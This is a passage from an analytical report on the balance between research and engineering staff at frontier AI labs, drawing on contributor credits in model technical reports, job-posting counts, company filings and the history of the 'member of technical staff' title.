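Part of that growth may come from the rule for who gets on the list. Meta counted people as core contributors to Llama 3 if they had worked on it for at least two thirds of the project, and as contributors if they had worked on it for at least one fifth. If Meta had listed only the 236 core contributors, the list would have been about three and a half times as long as Llama 2's. The Llama 2 paper gives no rule, so it is unclear which comparison is fairer. Llama 3 was also a broader project, with experiments on images, video and speech.

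The rule allows a rough estimate of how much labor the names represent. If everyone worked full time while on the project, the core contributors would equal 157 to 236 people working for its whole length, and the other 321 would equal 64 to 214. In total, the 557 names would represent about 220 to 450 full-time jobs.

Meta listed its contributors without stating who did which task, even though it called decisions about the division of labor "pivotal" to the project's success. For example, a separate team collected and processed the pre-training data and had strong incentives to keep test questions out of it. Only a small group of researchers who were not developing the model could run or see the human evaluations.

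The Chinese lab DeepSeek credits its staff in broad groups. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 150 names under "Research & Engineering", 31 under "Data Annotation" and 18 under "Business & Compliance", with two people appearing in two groups. The first group makes up three quarters of the entries, but the list doesn't show how many of the 150 are engineers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) kept the same three groups, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) still lists research and engineering together.

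Other companies don't give contributors' roles. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Bai, Cai and colleagues, 2025), about a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, lists 64 core contributors in alphabetical order. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) lists Apple's contributors in random order.

StepFun, another Chinese company, is an exception. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that researches questions and writes reports. It lists 25 people under research and data, 19 under evaluation, 17 under infrastructure and six as sponsors. The infrastructure group makes up a quarter of the 67 names, close to infrastructure's share of the Gemini leads in 2023. But StepFun's list covers one team building an agent, so its infrastructure work was probably quite different from Google's.

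### Credits by task in 2026

Some reports from 2026 do say who did which tasks, but the examples here come from small research projects that trained models with far fewer people than a frontier lab. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Nakamura, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of a Japanese research consortium into 11 categories and names 17 people. The three who set up the infrastructure also worked on the model's architecture and pre-training methods, and Takashi Kodama appears in ten of the 11 categories. It makes little sense to ask how many members of such a small team are engineers.

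*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) names 27 people who worked on an experimental kind of language model. The three listed under infrastructure have no other credits. At the other extreme, Yuliang Liu has credits for designing and optimizing the architecture, training and evaluating the model, and analyzing data, among other tasks. This project was only slightly larger than the Japanese one but had separate infrastructure staff, so team size alone doesn't determine whether research and engineering are separate.

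Credit categories can hide the division between research and engineering. *Olmo 3* (Bhagia, Rangapur and colleagues, 2025) credits 14 people with "model architecture, infrastructure, and training methodology" as a single item, and another 16 with post-training infrastructure and methods. The sorting rule for GPT-4 would put all 30 credits under "other".

The lists differ in what they include, so the numbers of names below are only roughly comparable:

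| Model or system | Report date | Names | What the list gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 31 | Tasks |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 68 for pre-training | Tasks |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 68 | Rank |
| Gemini 1.0 | December 2023 | 34 leads | Tasks, for the leads |
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | 557 | Time on the project |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 197 | Three broad groups |
| Gemini 2.5 | July 2025 | Over 3,000, according to Google | No roles |
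| Qwen3-VL | November 2025 | 64 core contributors | No roles |
| Step-DeepResearch | December 2025 | 67 | Four broad groups |
| NCP-ArchPreview | September 2026 | 27 | Tasks |
| LLM-jp-4 | October 2026 | 17 | Tasks |

OpenAI's credits for GPT-4 name well over 100 people and give tasks for nearly all of them, but the long lists for Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 don't give individual tasks. None of these three reports gives a reason. Writing a line about each of 3,000 people would take a lot of work, and labs may also want to keep competitors from learning who runs their clusters.

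### What a credit leaves out

Credits in the GPT-4 report don't show how long each person worked, so someone who spent a week on a data filter would get the same credit as someone who spent a year on it. Some credits are also for work that is neither research nor engineering. Two of the 36 people credited under data, Che Chang and Sheila Dunning, also appear under "Legal", so their contribution to the data may have been legal advice.

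Labs also differ in whom they credit. In *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI credited 13 people for inference compute (the machines that run the finished model for users) and 13 for "GTM, Pricing, Finance" (GTM stands for "go-to-market", or sales and launch work). Counting every name as a researcher or engineer would therefore overstate the technical staff. For Qwen3-VL, Alibaba thanked seven teams but named only their leaders. If those teams supplied computing or data, much of the engineering staff is missing from the list.

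The same problem affects data annotation, the work of writing or labeling examples for training. DeepSeek named 31 annotators. Llama 3 was trained with millions of human instructions and preference judgments, but Meta's list covers people at Meta, so it would leave out any outside annotators. Comparing the two lists could make DeepSeek look more reliant on annotation simply because it named the people who did it.

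A list can also include people who have left the team. DeepSeek marked ten of the 150 names under research and engineering as former members. Adding up the names from several reports would count many people twice, because projects share staff.

The share of credits for infrastructure also depends on the section. GPT-4's deployment section has 22 credits for inference infrastructure and reliability engineering and only five for inference research. The evaluation section has long lists for safety testing and for analyzing the model's effects on society, and much of that work is neither infrastructure nor methods. The 53 percent for infrastructure covers only pre-training, the stage where clusters matter most.

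### Did the engineering share rise, or only become visible?

GPT-3 and GPT-4 are the best comparison because OpenAI credited people by task for both. Eleven people in the GPT-3 contribution statement worked only on testing the model, studying its effects or advising. Excluding them leaves 20 people, compared with 68 in GPT-4's pre-training section. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a person can have several kinds of credit.

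| People with at least one credit for | GPT-3 (20 people) | GPT-4 pre-training (68 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 16 (80%) | 33 (49%) |
| Data | 2 (10%) | 36 (53%) |
| Infrastructure or data | 17 (85%) | 60 (88%) |
| Methods | 10 (50%) | 15 (22%) |

The number of people working on infrastructure doubled, but their share of the team fell. That fall may not be real, because six of the 16 people counted under infrastructure for GPT-3 have only a credit that combines building the models with building the infrastructure. Some of them may have mainly built models. Without those six, the 2020 share would be 50 percent, about the same as in 2023. The drop in methods is also uncertain, since four of the ten people counted there for GPT-3 are included only because they ran pre-training experiments, a task that OpenAI did not list separately for GPT-4.

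The infrastructure share could have appeared to rise between GPT-3 and GPT-4 simply because OpenAI began naming engineers it had previously left out. Some people did become more visible. The GPT-3 paper thanked Greg Brockman and Michael Petrov only for helping to run evaluations, while the GPT-4 report listed them as leads for infrastructure and hardware correctness. Unnamed infrastructure and supercomputing teams also worked on GPT-3, so counting them would raise the 2020 share and make a real rise between the two models less likely. If those teams had ten more members, for example, the 2020 share would be 26 out of 30, or 87 percent.

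The clearest change is in data work, where the number of people credited rose from two for GPT-3 to 36 for GPT-4. Better record-keeping could explain some of the increase, since the longer GPT-4 list probably includes people with small contributions. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because the GPT-3 acknowledgments thank one other person for discussions about data collection and don't mention a data team.

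The credits don't show a shift toward engineering between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, although two reports from one lab are weak evidence. The share of people who did some engineering was already 85 percent for GPT-3 and hardly changed if data work counts as engineering, and it stayed flat or fell if data work is excluded. A large shift in pre-training could have happened before GPT-3, when teams were smaller. It could also have happened after GPT-4, but the later lists from Google, Meta and DeepSeek don't separate research from engineering well enough to tell.

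## What do job openings and company filings show about who the labs employ?

Labs' careers pages describe the jobs they want to fill across the whole company. The credits in a technical report cover only one project, and those from Google, Meta and DeepSeek don't show who did which task. Anthropic also had to disclose information about its staff and costs when it prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026. Job openings and filings are both recent sources, but they mix technical staff with salespeople, lawyers and accountants.

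### Research as a share of all openings

*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, sorts the jobs that leading labs had open in early March 2026 into categories. Research made up 12 percent of openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. The largest category at both companies was "go-to-market" (sales and related work). Over a year, its share had grown from 17 to 31 percent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI.

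A small research share of all openings does not show that engineers outnumber researchers. Suppose a lab has 20 research openings and 20 engineering openings. If it adds 60 sales openings, research falls from 50 percent of openings to 20 percent, even though the numbers of research and engineering openings are still equal.

But sales hiring explains only part of the low figures. Without the sales jobs, research would be 17 percent of openings at Anthropic (12 out of 69) and 10 percent at OpenAI (7 out of 72). Openings outside sales and research, which are 57 percent of the total at Anthropic and 65 percent at OpenAI, include engineers, lawyers, product managers and other staff. Denain and Hutcheson give no overall figure for engineering.

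Engineers would outnumber researchers if they accounted for just over a fifth of those remaining openings at Anthropic and about a ninth at OpenAI. OpenAI's project to design its own chips had 21 openings, mostly for engineers, or 3 percent of the company's total. That implies about 700 openings in all, about 50 of them in research. OpenAI also had 15 openings for a consumer device and seven for robotics, although some of those may be research jobs.

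Counting every job with "engineer" in the title would overstate how many engineers build models, because many sales jobs now use the word. Forward deployed engineers, for example, help customers fit AI into their businesses. Denain and Hutcheson found that technical jobs of this kind grew in a year from 5 to 11 percent of openings at Anthropic and from 11 to 17 percent at OpenAI. People in these jobs may write a lot of code, but they don't build models.

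### Why the counts disagree

Other counts of the same labs' openings gave quite different results. TrueUp, a job-search site, has an undated count for Anthropic. The newsletter post *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, probably from around the start of 2026, used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to sort openings at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An anonymous website, *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, classified more than 3,000 openings at 25 companies in May 2026.

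| Lab | Count | Research | Sales and related work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Denain and Hutcheson, March 2026 | 12% | 31% |
| Anthropic | TrueUp, undated | 6% | 12% |
| OpenAI | Denain and Hutcheson, March 2026 | 7% | 28% |
| OpenAI | *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, undated | 7 openings | About 40% |
| Google DeepMind | *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, undated | 36% | 6% |
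| Google DeepMind | *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, May 2026 | 39%, including safety | 1 opening |

Research makes up a several times larger share of openings at Google DeepMind than at the others, partly because Google's existing sales staff sell its models, so it hardly needs salespeople of its own. DeepSeek is similar. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) found only one sales job among its 47 openings and notes that it has the backing of another company, High-Flyer. But most of the gap remains when sales jobs are excluded. Research would then be about 38 percent of Google DeepMind's openings by the newsletter's count, compared with 17 percent at Anthropic and 10 percent at OpenAI by Denain and Hutcheson's count.

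The two research figures for OpenAI are harder to reconcile. The newsletter found seven research openings, while 7 percent of OpenAI's March listings would be about 50. The newsletter's total for all three labs combined was also about the same as OpenAI's total alone in March. Either OpenAI's hiring grew very quickly between the two counts or the newsletter missed many of OpenAI's openings.

The newsletter's author suggested three reasons for the low number: OpenAI's research teams were full, it hired researchers through private channels, or "the research phase is over". The last is unlikely, because Denain and Hutcheson found that in March OpenAI was advertising for researchers to develop new reinforcement learning methods.

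### Where to count a research engineer

Comparing the number of research and engineering jobs requires deciding how to classify jobs that involve both. For example, Anthropic advertised for a research engineer to help build a web crawler, a program that downloads pages from across the internet. The person would also run experiments to measure and improve the quality of the data. This job would count as engineering if classified by its main product, software, but as research if classified by its experiments.

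Anthropic's own job categories don't separate researchers from engineers. Its "AI Research & Engineering" category includes advertisements for a *Research Engineer, Discovery*, on a team trying to build an "AI scientist", and a *Data Operations Manager*, whose job includes managing outside suppliers of data. Counting the whole category as either research or engineering would wrongly include the manager.

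Many of the software jobs also support research. Anthropic's *Join our team* page lists openings for a software engineer to work on a research data platform and another to work on sandboxing (isolating the machines on which models run commands). It also lists openings for a research engineer and an engineer to write kernels for TPUs, Google's AI chips. Faster kernels let researchers run more experiments, though the engineer who writes them may never propose a new learning method.

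### The split within technical openings

TrueUp has the most useful figures on Anthropic's job openings because it counts software engineering and research separately. It listed 148 of the 406 openings under software engineering and 26 under research, so software engineering made up 85 percent of the two categories combined.

That figure is probably too high, for two reasons. First, TrueUp put only 12 percent of Anthropic's openings under sales, compared with Denain and Hutcheson's 31 percent, so some of the jobs it counted as software engineering may involve working with customers. Denain and Hutcheson put technical jobs that involve such work at 11 percent of openings, which would be about 45 of the 406. Second, TrueUp's research share is half of Denain and Hutcheson's. At 12 percent, research would have 49 of the 406 openings instead of 26. The other 23 could be research engineers whom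 TrueUp counted as software engineers.

| How to count Anthropic's technical openings | Research | Engineering | Engineering share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueUp's categories | 26 | 148 | 85% |
| Remove 45 customer-facing engineers | 26 | 103 | 80% |
| Move 23 research engineers to research | 49 | 125 | 72% |
| Do both | 49 | 80 | 62% |

Engineering has a majority in every row. These are rough estimates, since they combine counts from different dates and assume that all the jobs in question were counted under software engineering. For an even split, 61 of TrueUp's 148 software engineering openings would have to be for research engineers and all 61 would have to count as research. If 45 of the 148 were customer-facing, 39 would be enough. Either number is possible, since Anthropic uses the title "research engineer" freely, including for jobs like building a web crawler.

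The May count lists about 670 openings at OpenAI, including 70 for model infrastructure (10 percent) and 60 for hardware (9 percent). If research was still at 7 percent, as in March, it had about 47 openings. Infrastructure and hardware would then make up 73 percent of the openings in these three groups, which exclude product engineers. This estimate is weaker than the one for Anthropic because the May count is anonymous and includes no explanation of its categories.

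Google DeepMind may be an exception. In May, 26 of its about 67 openings were in research and safety, and another 20 were in product, robotics or sales. Even if the remaining 21 or so were all for engineers, engineering openings would outnumber research ones only if some of the product or robotics openings were for engineers too. But Google DeepMind can presumably rely on Google's infrastructure engineers, as it does on Google's salespeople, and those engineers would not appear among its openings.

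None of these counts shows a shift toward engineers, because none gives the split between research and engineering at two dates. The year-long comparison in Denain and Hutcheson's analysis covers only sales. According to its *Leading AI companies*, Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, called Frontier Lab Hiring, which it updated on November 25, 2026. Sorting postings from this archive at two dates by the same rule, with research engineers in a separate category, would show whether the mix of openings had changed.

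### How openings differ from hires

Even a perfect count of job openings would not show the mix of people who join. As Denain and Hutcheson point out, a single listing for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten or none. A team with 20 openings could be large and growing, or might not exist yet.

Some postings stay up for years. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page on an anonymous job-tracking site, listed 749 open jobs at OpenAI in August 2026. The oldest, for a researcher in robustness and safety training, had been open for 3.2 years, and another, for a software engineer in collective communication (the exchange of data such as gradients between chips), for 2.3 years. FirstIn suggests that such jobs are hard to fill. OpenAI may also be hiring repeatedly from each posting, in which case a count of postings would understate its hiring for these teams.

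A count on a single day also gives extra weight to jobs that take longer to fill. Suppose a lab advertises 10 research jobs and 10 engineering jobs each month, and takes one month to fill a research job and three months to fill an engineering job. On a typical day it will have 10 research openings and 30 engineering openings. Engineering would make up 75 percent of the openings but only half of the hires. If research jobs took longer to fill, the count would overstate research hiring instead.

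Careers pages are most likely to miss senior researchers. Labs have made very large pay offers to individual researchers, whom they can approach directly without advertising a job. Job openings also leave out employees who change roles within a lab and teams that join through acquisitions. If private recruiting is more common for researchers than for engineers, the estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI overstate the engineering share of hires.

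The work engineers do can also change without affecting any of these counts. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company itself, found that junior positions were a shrinking share of its technical hiring and that hiring managers were putting more emphasis on autonomy and judgment relative to technical expertise and implementation. By Wu and colleagues' count in June 2026, leading US labs already asked for an average of at least 5.5 years of work experience in their technical openings, compared with 1.6 years at Chinese labs. If Anthropic now expects its engineers to decide what to build as well as how to build it, it may be hiring some of them for skills that labs used to look for mainly in research scientists.

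### Anthropic's headcount and personnel costs

A company must file a registration statement describing its business and finances before it can sell shares to the US public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated October 26. According to EconoTimes's report on the filing, Anthropic's staff grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on September 30, 2026.

So at least 82 percent of Anthropic's staff in September had joined in the previous 21 months, and the share is higher if any of the original 940 had left. Its mix of staff therefore depends mostly on recent hiring, so its job openings are a better guide to its workforce than they would be at a company that was hardly growing.

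The headcount in a company filing covers every kind of employee, from research scientists to accountants. US disclosure rules ask companies to describe their workforce, including the number of employees, where this matters to investors, but don't require them to separate researchers from engineers. Companies often report research and development as a single expense, which would normally include the pay of both groups, so at best it separates spending on technical staff from spending on salespeople.

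Anthropic's personnel expenses don't show the split either. They rose 486 percent from a year earlier to $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, which implies about $540 million in the first half of 2025. Stock-based pay accounted for $1.9 billion of the increase and cash pay for $510 million. Anthropic attributed both to headcount growth. But the cost of stock-based pay also depends on the shares' value when the company grants them, so spending can rise much faster than headcount.

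An outsider would need to know what each group earns to estimate the number of researchers from the total pay bill. A few hundred researchers with very high pay and thousands of engineers with lower pay could cost the same as a more even mix of the two with similar salaries.

### Annotators and contractors

Headcounts also leave out many people who contribute to a model but work for outside suppliers. These include data annotators and specialists who write difficult tasks, such as chemistry problems with answers that a program can check.

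xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, seems to do more of this work in-house. Denain and Hutcheson found 27 openings there for work on human data, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no openings specifically for human labelers. They write that other labs also use human labeling at scale but tend to outsource it or hire for it less visibly. The May count on *What frontier AI labs are actually building* put 29 percent of xAI's openings under data. That would be about 73 jobs, as many as xAI had in model infrastructure and hardware combined (72). The category probably includes data engineers as well as annotators.

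Whether a lab outsources annotation can greatly change its apparent mix of staff. Suppose two labs each employ 300 researchers, 500 engineers and 200 people in other jobs, and each uses 1,000 annotators. The first gets its annotators from a supplier, so engineers make up 50 percent of its 1,000 employees. The second employs its annotators directly, so engineers make up only 25 percent of its 2,000 employees. Yet both labs have five engineers for every three researchers.

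Leaving annotators out of both counts solves that problem, but the counts still miss engineering that a lab buys from outside. Anthropic has a team that builds reinforcement learning environments and also manages outside vendors. The engineers who build environments at Anthropic are part of its technical staff, but vendors' engineers who do the same work aren't, so a lab that buys more of its environments will appear to rely less on engineers than it does.

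## Why do some labs give researchers and engineers the same title?

OpenAI and Anthropic call both researchers and engineers "member of technical staff", so their job titles don't show who does which job. If the labs chose the shared title because the two jobs had merged, it would be evidence that large models changed the work. The title's history gives some reasons to doubt that they chose it for this reason.

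### From Bell Labs to OpenAI

Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, used the title from the 1960s onwards, according to the recruiting firm Jack & Jill. Xerox PARC, the California research center that developed much of the modern personal computer in the 1970s, also used it.

The title "member of technical staff" reached OpenAI through Alan Kay, a computer scientist who had worked at PARC. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told the story in 2023. The founders did not want to "bucket people into researchers and engineers", a phrase quoted in *Workday exec trades CTO title for 'member of technical staff' role* (2026), a Business Insider article reposted by the site 1001rss. According to Jay (2026), in *Anthropic's New Headline for Andrej Karpathy*, they spent a lot of time on the question until Kay told them the title PARC had used, which they adopted unchanged.

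Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, explained the reasoning in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* (2025). Many of OpenAI's first employees came from Google Brain, where, by McGrew's account, people with PhDs were researchers and software engineers handled data and implementation. The researchers didn't feel they could "get their hands dirty" with that code. McGrew thought this was bad for the research, because "you can't understand the systems aspects of your research unless you're writing the code".

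McGrew's example was Alec Radford, who wrote his own programs to collect data and looked closely at the data before deciding what to try. This fits OpenAI's credits, which list Radford as one of the two people who prepared GPT-3's training data. Neither Radford nor Aditya Ramesh, another researcher McGrew praised, has a PhD. McGrew said the shared title gave such people a more level playing field.

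The founders chose the title when they started OpenAI in 2015, before large language models existed, to change how people worked. They only partly succeeded, and by 2018 OpenAI's safety team again had both research scientists and a research engineer, Daniel Ziegler. Brockman, who came from software engineering, wrote on his blog that for OpenAI's first three years he dreamed of becoming a machine learning expert "but made little progress towards that goal". If even a founder could spend three years on the engineering side, the title alone probably did not turn many engineers into researchers.

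### Anthropic's reasons

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, after GPT-3, and gave researchers and engineers the same title. In *Join the team making AI safe*, a careers page from July 2025, the company acknowledged that machine learning had historically separated engineering from research, but said that this boundary had "dissolved with the advent of large models". As evidence, it said that all of its papers had engineers as authors, "and often as first author", which in machine learning usually means the person who did most of the work.

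Anthropic did not say how many first authors were engineers, and outsiders can't easily count them because engineers and researchers share a title. Anthropic must have some way to tell them apart, or it could not make the claim. It may go by how people were hired. On the same page, it described its candidates as "strongly bimodal", meaning they fell into two distinct groups by their experience in research and engineering. It designed its interviews around that split and told people with an engineering background to apply as engineers, since they would "perform much better".

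Universities and software companies train people for different careers, but new employees can learn the other half of the job after they join, so both groups can end up doing similar work. About half of Anthropic's technical staff had no earlier experience in machine learning. But Anthropic tests engineers and researchers on different skills, which suggests that the jobs haven't fully merged.

By November 2026 Anthropic had replaced the page with *Shape how AI meets the world*. The new page no longer mentions the dissolved boundary between research and engineering or the single title, but it keeps the claim about first authors and the line "engineers here do lots of research, and researchers do lots of engineering". Anthropic cut the passage on engineers and researchers by about half, so it may have dropped those two points only to shorten the text.

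### "There are only engineers"

Elon Musk went further at xAI by rejecting the word "researcher" altogether. On July 29, 2025, an xAI employee, Aditya Gupta, posted that the company was looking for "researchers and engineers" to scale up its reinforcement learning environments with feedback from users. Musk replied that this wording was a "thinly-masked way of describing a two-tier engineering system" and that xAI was deleting the distinction that day. "There are only engineers," he wrote, and he called "researcher" a relic of academia, as NDTV reported. He also said that SpaceX, his rocket company, did more advanced research than all university labs combined without calling anyone a researcher.

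Gupta's post supports Musk's side fairly well, because Gupta asked for both researchers and engineers for the same project. If they would build the same environments and run the same experiments, two titles would mark a difference in rank more than in work. People with the higher title might get the interesting problems and most of the credit, while the others maintained the code. A single title could also make responsibility clearer, because someone who proposed a training method would have to get it running on the cluster and could not blame the engineers if it failed.

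The SpaceX comparison is weaker evidence. Even if Musk is right about how much research SpaceX does, the example shows only that a company can do research without a separate title for researchers, not that having one would have slowed SpaceX down.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected that research and engineering need different methods, time horizons and ways of judging people. In June 2026, he again distinguished the two roles, saying that an engineer tries several solutions to a given problem and "stops when the solution is good enough". A scientist, he said, asks new questions, compares various answers and writes about them, using methods sound enough to satisfy other scientists.

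Suppose a team makes five changes to a training method at once and the model improves. An engineer with a deadline can reasonably keep all five. A scientist would want to know which ones helped, and finding out could take five more training runs, each leaving out one change. Those runs wouldn't improve the current model, but they could matter a lot for the next one if a change that helps at this size does harm at ten times the size.

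Time horizons raise a similar problem. Suppose ten people each work on a risky idea that has a 10 percent chance of succeeding within a year. If the ideas are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 percent

A lab might gladly accept those odds, but on average nine of the ten people will have nothing to show at their annual review. A manager who expects steady results from everyone would push all ten toward safer projects, and the lab would lose its 65 percent chance.

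Musk was complaining mainly about rank and LeCun about how managers judge work, so a lab could act on both arguments by giving everyone one title and still letting some people spend years on ideas that will probably fail. PARC had a shared title, and Xerox kept the lab apart from its copier business. The danger LeCun described comes from judging everyone by a single standard. Musk's order seems more likely to lead to that than OpenAI's neutral title does, because the order defined all the work as engineering.

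### Where the separate titles survive

Google DeepMind still hires research scientists under that name. Its October 2026 advertisement for *Research Scientist, Philosophy and Human Values* lists "defining critical research questions" among the main responsibilities, so this is clearly a research job. Meta uses the title more loosely. Piskala quotes a new employee who said Meta hires research scientists for both research and software engineering, and "what they actually do depends on the team".

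OpenAI and Anthropic also use separate titles when they advertise jobs:

| Lab | Shared title | Examples of job names still in use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Member of technical staff | Research engineer, research scientist |
| Anthropic | Member of technical staff | Research engineer, research scientist, TPU kernel engineer |
| Google DeepMind | None | Research engineer, research scientist |
| Meta | None | Research engineer, research scientist |

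OpenAI advertised for a recruiter to look for "AI researchers, research engineers, and technical scientists", so its hiring staff evidently find the categories useful. Anthropic had an opening in April 2026 for a "Staff Research Engineer". At software companies "staff" usually marks a senior rank, so this posting includes a type of work and a level, both of which the shared title omits.

Anthropic also manages some engineering separately. When it hired Rahul Patil as chief technology officer, it announced that he would oversee an engineering organization covering product, compute, infrastructure, inference, data science and security, a list that does not include pre-training. The people who run the clusters and the people who design the training may therefore report to different managers, even if they have the same title.

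Anthropic seems willing to hire either a scientist or an engineer for much the same job, at least on its pre-training team. It advertised for a "Research Engineer" on that team, and the job site Gravityer carried another Anthropic posting for a "Research Engineer/Research Scientist" on the same team. Both postings describe the work as "at the intersection of cutting-edge research and practical engineering", and their introductions are otherwise almost identical.

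Sakana AI, a smaller lab in Tokyo, uses both the old and new titles for one job. In its November 2026 posting for a *Member of Technical Staff (LLM Development)*, it says the person will work "in a capacity equivalent to a Research Engineer". The duties include forming hypotheses, writing the code, testing the results and taking responsibility for one area of the model. Sakana AI asks for a master's degree or similar experience and treats published papers as a bonus. In the 2010s a lab might have split this job between a scientist and an engineer.

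### Did labs share the title because the work had merged?

This explanation fits OpenAI poorly, because OpenAI had the title before it had large language models. It fits Anthropic better, but Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and could have brought the title with them.

Labs can train large models while keeping separate titles for researchers and engineers. Google DeepMind has kept them, though it trains the same kind of models at a similar scale to labs that use a single title. Meta also kept its old titles while training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips.

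The work of researchers and engineers still overlapped. In GPT-4's pre-training credits, seven of the 15 people listed for methods were also listed for infrastructure. At DeepMind, research engineers often led projects despite their separate title. Overlapping work may make a shared title easier to keep, but a lab can have either one without the other.

### Equal status for engineers

The founders mostly explain the shared title as a matter of status, and this explanation fits the dates best. Brockman wrote that in AI "great engineers are able to contribute at the same level as great researchers". Equal standing also gave OpenAI something to offer engineers. Catherine Olsson had noted in 2017 that their work could be a dead end elsewhere.

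Founders have an interest in describing their company as fair, so their statements are better evidence of their intentions than of the results. Members of technical staff were not all paid the same. Visa filings from 2025 list salaries of $300,000 to $405,000 for the role at Anthropic and $210,000 to $530,000 at OpenAI, according to the Business Insider article. The filings don't show whether researchers earned more than engineers.

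Ranks can also persist informally when a company has no official ones. Jay points to the video game company Valve and the early years of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Both tried to do without a formal hierarchy, and critics complained that a hidden one had taken its place. Visible ranks at least let engineers know what a promotion would require.

### Hiding people from recruiters

A shared, vague title makes it harder for rival labs to find and hire each other's best people. Lasn argues in *Anthropic's Member of Technical Staff (MTS) Title Explained* that if everyone has the same title, competitors can't tell senior employees from new ones on LinkedIn. Lasn, a software developer with no stated connection to Anthropic, makes clear that this is a guess about the company's motives.

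Hiding employees' roles from rival recruiters is a weak explanation for the origin of the title "member of technical staff", since Bell Labs and PARC used it long before anyone could search for staff online. Labs also disclose much of this information themselves. OpenAI's GPT-4 report named its "throughput lead" and its "hardware correctness lead". When Peter Bailis joined Anthropic as a member of technical staff in 2026, a spokesperson confirmed that he would work on reinforcement learning engineering.

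A shared title probably gives the most protection to people who don't appear in papers or the news, such as an infrastructure engineer who has spent years keeping a cluster running. Those people may not want the protection. Jay quotes one commenter who objected that employees are not a company's property and have a right to show other employers what they can do.

### A plain title with prestige

Bailis had been chief technology officer of Workday, a large maker of human resources software, for less than a year, according to The Next Web's *Workday’s CTO traded his C-suite title for a technical staff role* (2026). Several other well-known people have taken the title at Anthropic:

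| Person | Earlier position | Move to technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Mike Krieger | Co-founder of Instagram, then Anthropic's chief product officer | Early 2026 |
| Bryan McCann | Co-founder and technology chief of the search company You.com | March 2026 |
| Peter Bailis | Technology chief of Workday | March 2026 |
| Andrej Karpathy | Founding member of OpenAI | May 2026 |
| Ross Nordeen | Co-founder of xAI | May 2026 |

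The dates for McCann and Nordeen come from KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, and CRN's *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*. Henry Shi, who pointed out the pattern on X, had made the same move from his job as technology chief at Super.com.

Moves like these have made the title attractive, but the prestige came from the labs and the people they hired. It can't explain why OpenAI's founders chose an obscure title in 2015. It may help explain why other companies now copy it. By October 2026 the title was familiar enough for a human resources magazine to ask how companies that use it should handle pay, promotion and seniority, in Dunham (2026), *AI labs are giving everyone the same title. Does seniority still matter?*

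Famous employees also lose little by giving up a grander title. Karpathy joined the pre-training team, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), and any future employer will know who he is. Jay notes that an engineer with three years' experience is in a different position. A more specific title could be that engineer's best bargaining chip in the next job search.

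### What a change of title can prove

A lab can change its titles in a day, as Musk did, without changing anyone's work. The new titles are good evidence of what managers want to encourage. To show that the work also changed, a lab could compare how often people hired as engineers chose the research question, or how often scientists fixed the training software, before and after the titles changed.

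xAI adopted the shared title later, so it could check whether people it once called engineers now lead more of its research. OpenAI can't make this comparison because it had the shared title from the start. Some of the change at xAI could come from better tools or a new project, so it would help to compare xAI with a lab that kept its old titles.

Anthropic could provide simpler evidence by publishing the share of its first authors who were hired through the engineering interview. A high share would support its claim that engineers do research there, and a rising share would suggest that the two roles are still merging. Without such figures, a shared title mainly makes it harder for outsiders to count a lab's researchers.

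## How many researchers does a lab have if engineers count, and if they do not?

Government statisticians had to decide who counts as a researcher long before AI labs gave everyone the same title. In 1963, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, met with national experts in Frascati, Italy, to agree on rules for surveys of research and development (R&D). Countries around the world now use these rules. The seventh edition, the *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), classifies people by the tasks they do, whatever their job title, degree or seniority.

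### Researchers, technicians and support staff

The OECD defines researchers as professionals "engaged in the conception or creation of new knowledge". They may develop software and techniques as well as theories, and managers who plan the scientific side of a project also count as researchers. Technicians apply existing concepts and methods, normally under a researcher's supervision. Technicians typically do tasks such as writing computer programs, carrying out experiments, and operating and repairing research equipment. Other supporting staff are the administrators, secretaries and craftspeople who work directly on research projects.

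Job titles at AI labs don't match the categories of researcher and technician. Daniel Ziegler was doing a researcher's work when he chose the next experiment as a research engineer at OpenAI, while a research scientist at Meta who mainly wrote backend software may have been doing the work of a technician.

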